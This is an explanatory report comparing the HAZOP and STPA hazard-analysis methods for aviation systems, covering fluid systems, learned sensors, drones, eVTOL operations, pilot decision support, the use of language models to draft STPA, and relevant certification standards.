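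How much this helps depends on why the network misses a sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the software needs detections in three out of five images to confirm it. If the misses are independent, the software fails to confirm the sign only 0.9% of the time. But if low sun causes the misses and affects all five images alike, it fails nearly 10% of the time. An STPA team could identify glare as a reason for the brakes not to engage, but engineers would need image sequences recorded in glare to find out which figure is closer.

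## Which method suits which kind of aviation system

The choice between HAZOP and STPA depends mainly on how a system is most likely to cause harm. If a quantity such as pressure can go out of range, a team can find the problem quickly with HAZOP's guide words. If the danger comes from decisions that several people and computers make about the same aircraft, STPA's control structure is a better starting point.

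The table suggests which method a team with limited time should use first. "Published case" means that researchers have applied that method to such a system, not that they have shown it to be better than the other.

| System | Dominant failure | First method | What the second method adds | What testing must supply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, hydrogen and hydraulic systems | Wrong flow, pressure or temperature, or a leak | HAZOP | STPA: unsafe valve and pump commands | Pressures, temperatures and leak rates on a rig | Reasoning from cases in process plants |
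| Learned sensor in otherwise conventional avionics | Plausible but wrong output | HAZOP, with guide words for the scene | STPA: how large an error matters, and to whom | Size of the errors in each condition | Published case for computer vision, reasoning for aircraft |
| Drone flown by an end-to-end learned policy | Unsafe manoeuvre in unfamiliar conditions | STPA, by phase of the mission | HAZOP: ways each sensor input could be wrong | Failure rates in each condition and across whole missions | Published case, in simulation only |
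| eVTOL operations with several organisations | Conflicting decisions and missing feedback | STPA | HAZOP: faults in messages and inside the aircraft | How long people take to share information and act on it | Published case for STPA, reasoning for HAZOP |
| Drone swarms and traffic management | Disturbances that spread between aircraft | STPA | HAZOP: late, missing or false messages | Whether disturbances grow or die out | Mostly reasoning |
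| Decision support for pilots or controllers | Person follows bad advice or ignores good advice | STPA | HAZOP: late, missing or unnecessary advice | How people respond to correct and false alerts | Reasoning |

### Fuel, hydrogen and hydraulics

Aircraft fluid systems resemble the chemical plants for which ICI developed HAZOP. The system drawings already show the nodes, and flow, pressure and temperature are natural attributes to examine.

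Suppose an aircraft carries liquid hydrogen at about −253 °C in a pipe with a valve at each end. A HAZOP team applies the guide word MORE to pressure and asks what could raise the pressure in the pipe. If both valves close, the trapped liquid warms and turns into gas. At normal temperature and pressure, that gas would fill more than 800 times the liquid's volume, so the team would recommend a relief valve.

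STPA adds an explanation of why both valves might close. The fuel computer could close one because a transfer has finished, while the fire-protection system closes the other because it has detected a possible leak. Each command is reasonable on its own. The analysts might then notice that the relief valve would release hydrogen just when the fire-protection system was supposed to contain it.

A project should therefore not rely on HAZOP alone if software operates the valves. The HAZOP team at the fertilizer plant missed this kind of problem. The UK CAA covers STPA in a document about hydrogen in aviation, and explains that it needs additional risk assessment tools for increasingly complex aviation systems. STPA would be the better first method for a hydrogen refuelling operation, where an airport, a fuel supplier and an aircraft crew all make decisions.

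### Aircraft with learned components

A learned sensor in otherwise conventional avionics has one clearly defined output, which makes a good HAZOP node. Analysts can then use CV-HAZOP's checklist to identify scene conditions that might make the output wrong. STPA's advice to look for unexpected conditions is much less specific.

An end-to-end policy is harder to divide into parts for analysis. Airbus (2025) used STPA on a drone that inspects aircraft. The drone's control structure has separate actions for setting the flight plan, choosing manual or automatic control, generating thrust and setting motor speeds, and analysts can look for unsafe versions of each. An end-to-end policy replaces much of this chain with one network, so HAZOP has few internal flows to examine and STPA has few separate commands.

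Analysts can divide the mission into phases, as in RL-STPA, and examine each one. They can also use HAZOP to consider deviations in the inputs, such as a late laser scan. Neither method can predict how the learned policy will respond, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

Those tests also need to reflect where the drone will fly. Mbaye and colleagues point out that the severity of losing an unmanned aircraft can depend on whether it is over a city or the countryside. For the same policy, a failure rate that is tolerable over a forest might be unacceptable over a street.

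### Several organisations or many aircraft

In eVTOL operations, no single company's drawings show how the regulator, operator, airfield and air traffic control affect one another. An STPA analysis can include all four and can begin before the aircraft design is complete. Elizebeth and colleagues argue for assessing safety at this stage because later changes are harder to make.

HAZOP becomes useful once engineers have defined the messages between organisations. In the Warwick study's example of an aircraft that leaves its planned route, a team could apply the guide word LATE to the position report and ask how old the report can be before a clearance becomes dangerous. A separate HAZOP could cover the battery and its cooling system, since the Warwick analysts treated the aircraft as a black box.

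For a drone swarm, STPA can show which aircraft respond to which others, but not whether a disturbance will grow. Suppose ten drones follow a leader in a line, and each reproduces 90% of the position error of the drone ahead. If the leader is 1 m out of position, the last drone will be out by 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 m. If each drone reproduces 110% of the error, the last will be out by 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 m. The control structure is the same in both cases, so engineers need a simulation with realistic delays and numbers of aircraft to find out which applies.

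The evidence for using STPA on swarms is limited. Kaloudi and Li's assessment was conceptual, and Downes and Chung simulated only two aircraft. There is more interest in using STPA for conventional traffic management. For example, EuroSTAMP's *Book of abstracts and presentations* (2024) lists an application to multiple air traffic control towers.

### Advice for pilots and controllers

Decision support software gives advice but leaves the decision to a person. The main danger is in how the two interact, which favours STPA because it treats the person as a controller whose beliefs can be wrong.

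CAA International, part of the UK CAA, reached a similar view in the SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025). Members of SafeTeam, a European project on digital assistants for aviation, held a two-day workshop on bow-tie diagrams, which place threats on one side of an unwanted event, consequences on the other and safeguards in between. They concluded that the diagrams were unsuitable for higher levels of automation.

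CAA International suggested STPA for automation on the flight deck and in air traffic control, and for decision-making tools that use AI. HAZOP was not among its alternatives. For tools that support landing and approach decisions, it suggested FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations combine. These suggestions are expert opinion rather than trial results, because the project's tools were too immature for a full comparison.

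One of SafeTeam's tools predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high to land safely. The following figures are invented. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, and the tool detects 90% of them but also gives false alerts on 5% of stable approaches:

- Correct alerts: 30 × 0.90 = 27
- False alerts: 970 × 0.05 = 48.5

Only 36% of the alerts are correct, even though both percentages in the tool's specification might look good. Pilots could learn to ignore the alerts. An STPA team would find this problem by asking why a pilot might continue an unstable approach after an alert. A HAZOP team could find it with the guide word COMMISSION, which covers unnecessary alerts. Only trials with pilots could show how many false alerts it takes before they stop responding.

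Some problems will be hard to test for. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, and several worried that normal flights provide too little data on rare emergencies. One also warned that controllers might not know which information came from an AI system, and so might misjudge how far to trust it.

### Using both methods in sequence

A project that has the resources for both methods should usually start with STPA, even for a learned sensor, because the team can then use the control structure to choose which data flows need a detailed HAZOP. Fluid systems are an exception, since their drawings already show the nodes.

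| Step | Work | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. STPA | Analyse the whole system, including people | Critical data flows, who uses them, and limits on error and delay |
| 2. HAZOP | Apply guide words to those flows and to the scene | Conditions to test, with a pass limit for each, and proposed safeguards |
| 3. Tests | Cover the operational design domain | Measured errors and delays, and failures that nobody predicted |

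In the taxi example, STPA shows that the controller and the monitor both depend on the offset estimate. Suppose engineers respond to test failure A by lowering the alarm threshold from 3 m to 1.5 m. The same drift and delays now take the aircraft to

1.5 m + 0.87 m/s × 5 s = 5.9 m

This leaves 1.1 m before the 7 m limit. If the estimate is more than 1.1 m too small, the alarm will come too late. The STPA team gives the 1.1 m margin to the HAZOP team, which can then separate harmless errors from dangerous ones.

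The HAZOP team looks for conditions that could cause an error of that size, such as worn markings, wet concrete or a long shadow. It also proposes safeguards, including a second source of position. The team gives each condition to the test engineers with the 1.1 m limit, so they know before testing what counts as a failure.

Four kinds of light, three runway surfaces and two kinds of marking give 24 combinations to test. If a combination passes 299 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Testing all 24 this way takes 7,176 runs, which is practical in a simulator. Engineers should add runs with randomly chosen conditions to catch problems that nobody listed, such as TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's shadow.

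Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates the FAA expects. For a target of one failure in ten million flight hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours of testing without a failure. So they also need a safeguard that does not depend on the neural network, and a fault tree to show how the network and the safeguard could fail together.

The results may also change the original STPA. For example, if trials showed that pilots in low sun take 4.5 seconds to respond instead of 3, the aircraft would reach 7.2 m even with a perfect estimate. Limiting the taxi speed to 8 m/s in low sun would reduce this to 6.0 m and leave a margin of 1.0 m. The team would need to check its earlier test results against this tighter limit.

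Developers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the network. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees warned that every round of training can create hazards that earlier versions did not have. The STPA needs less revision if the network's role stays the same. Repeating the tests is manageable under current practice because airborne software cannot learn during flight. Developers can add new data only through further development and recertification, so aircraft fly with the version that was tested.

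The sequence has a weakness at the first handover, because the HAZOP team may never examine a physical connection, such as a shared power supply, that the STPA team left out of its diagram. The HAZOP team should therefore be free to add nodes from the wiring and layout drawings. Downes and Chung proposed a similar combination for unmanned aircraft, but nobody appears to have tested whether such a sequence finds more than either method alone.

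### Cost and skill

HAZOP depends mainly on its facilitator, while STPA requires more team members to learn a new way of thinking.

ICAO considers STPA "not complex to learn and apply" and points to free handbooks, tutorials and workshops. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) are more cautious in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, their report on the FAA-sponsored evaluation by regulators and NASA. They say that reading and workshops give only minimal familiarity, and they recommend an expert facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects.

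These views are compatible if ICAO means learning the steps and Thomas and Van Houdt mean leading a major project. McCafferty and Bumgardner soon became comfortable with STPA, but they may not have been able to check another team's work.

Technical ability is not enough for a good STPA either. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The analysts were very talented, but their work did not meet the sponsor's expectations. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, people who already know another method may find the change of approach particularly hard, while systems engineers, software engineers and human-factors specialists tend to learn quickly. A manufacturer whose safety staff mostly work with fault trees should allow for this difficulty.

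| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Skilled in running meetings and using guide words | Experienced in leading STPA projects |
| Training for others | Short introduction | Basic training, then practice on a real project |
| Design detail at the start | Drawings or defined data flows | A concept, with detail added later |
| Output from a small system | 20 flows and 6 guide words give 120 combinations | 20 control actions can give 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios |

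Although STPA can start from a concept, it still needs detail, as VTT's researchers found at the container terminal. An early analysis can identify which organisation needs what feedback, but it can't set a time limit for an alarm that nobody has designed.

ICAO warns that very small organisations may struggle with STPA because their staff are already busy and contractors carry out many of the activities. It suggests that several organisations share an analysis. It also advises beginners to start with simpler systems, and considers STPA unsuitable for quick decisions such as those in an in-flight emergency.

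### Drafting STPA with language models

The amount of writing in STPA makes it an obvious task for large language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested this on the *STPA Handbook*'s example of aircraft wheel brakes. People supplied the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and reviewers familiar with STPA graded them:

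| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios is too generous. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned hazards that the researchers had taken from other systems in the handbook, yet the reviewers graded all 22 as correct and useful. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. Other examples, such as "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity", don't explain how the failure would happen, so an engineer could not use them to improve the brakes.

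The unsafe control actions were better, but one of the five published examples links a failure to engage automatic braking with aircraft flying too close together. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data. Earlier studies they cite found that about half or fewer of such outputs were correct.

More importantly, the percentages do not show what the model left out. A model could write 50 correct entries and still miss the most important one. To measure omissions, researchers would need to test the model on a system with known flaws that it had not encountered in training.

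Martins, da Silva and colleagues, in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, measured omissions, but only for the first step of STPA. In 2025 they trained a smaller model to extract losses, hazards and safety constraints from descriptions of how aviation systems will operate. About 80% of what it extracted was correct, but it missed about 19% of what it should have found. If a hazard is missed in the first step, the analyst may not identify the unsafe control actions that lead to it in the third. Of the 134 documents in the dataset, 99 were AI-generated, so results on real projects could be worse.

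Martins and colleagues also built a second tool that identified incorrect extracted sentences with about 89% accuracy. Such a tool can catch a badly written hazard, but not one the first model left out, because there is no sentence to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a 2026 paper, proposes hazard analysis that validates itself with a form of STPA. Self-checking could improve consistency, but a model that lacks information about a danger is unlikely to detect that it is missing from the analysis.

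For now, a human team can sensibly use a language model to suggest additions after making its own list. The team should check that each suggestion names a real control action, states a context and leads to the right hazard. It should also search separately for omissions. In the taxi example, a language model might well suggest that the network could follow shadows, since people have written about that problem, but engineers would still need to test whether this network does.

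### What aviation authorities accept

SAE International accepts other processes in the scope statement of ARP4761A, though it names neither HAZOP nor STPA there. A manufacturer can therefore use either method to support its functional hazard assessment, but it must still show the regulator that the aircraft meets the certification requirements. Mbaye and colleagues consider STPA's role in the functional hazard assessment an open question.

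SAE has been drafting AIR6913, a document on using STPA alongside ARP4761A and ARP4754B. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reports that AIR6913 failed a ballot in the committee responsible for those two documents. Of the committee's 114 voting members, 80 voted for or against, and 48 of those (60%) approved, short of the 75% needed. The committee planned to work through the objections and vote again, but searches found no later result.

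SAE International has two other STPA documents, both for any industry. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), or J3187, gives advice on applying the method. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, covers what an analysis must include. For example, analysts must document the results of each sub-step, according to the MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025). A customer can require STPA in a contract and use J3307 to judge the work, but J3307 does not make STPA compulsory for civil aircraft.

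STPA can also be used for aviation cybersecurity. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists RTCA DO-356A, a document on airworthiness security methods, as using a security version of STPA. It also lists a proposed guide to STPA for aircraft from the standards body ASTM.

| Document | Status | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4761A | Published in 2023 | Permitted, not named in its scope | Permitted, not named in its scope |
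| AIR6913 | Failed a ballot reported in March 2025 | Outside its subject | Supports use with ARP4761A |
| J3187 | Revised in 2023 | Outside its subject | Recommended practice |
| J3307 | Issued in 2025 | Outside its subject | Requirements for those who adopt it |
| ICAO guidance | Version 1.0, 2024 | Mentioned only in passing | Supported, not required |
| FAA-sponsored evaluation | Published in 2024, not FAA policy | Not evaluated separately | Recommended by participants |
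| SafeTeam report | Published in 2025, not a formal CAA position | Not among its suggestions | Suggested for some automation |

In an FAA-sponsored evaluation of STPA, participants, including about 20 FAA experts, compared their STPA findings with those of earlier teams and with safety problems that had emerged in service. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found serious flaws that professional teams had missed. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

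The participants recommended pilot projects, more training and official guidance. Some wanted regulators to require STPA for new technology. Their support is credible because more than 80% had worked in certification and safety assessment. But Thomas helped develop STPA, the 737 MAX judgement was made with hindsight, and nobody applied the method to a complete certification project.

At the time of the evaluation, the FAA had no guidance for companies on preparing a submission that relied on STPA, and its staff had no criteria specific enough for reviewing one. This gives companies a reason to withhold their results, because a manufacturer that reports a new problem found with STPA may face a longer certification, while a competitor that never looked for the problem avoids the delay. The participants therefore argued that regulators should not wait for companies to bring them results from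 new methods.

Hayes and Skogstad write that aircraft manufacturing relies on certification and compliance, while air traffic management relies more on judging risks. CAA International says that regulators typically do not prescribe a method for assessing machine-learning systems in development, but ask whether the chosen method addresses the important safety problems. A team developing a tool for air traffic controllers may therefore find STPA easier to introduce than a team certifying an airliner would.

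Other documents specifically address AI: the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposal on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07), the machine-learning standard ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA's AI roadmap. It is unconfirmed whether any of them requires or names HAZOP or STPA, so a manufacturer with a learned component should check the current texts and agree on its methods with the regulator before the analysis starts.
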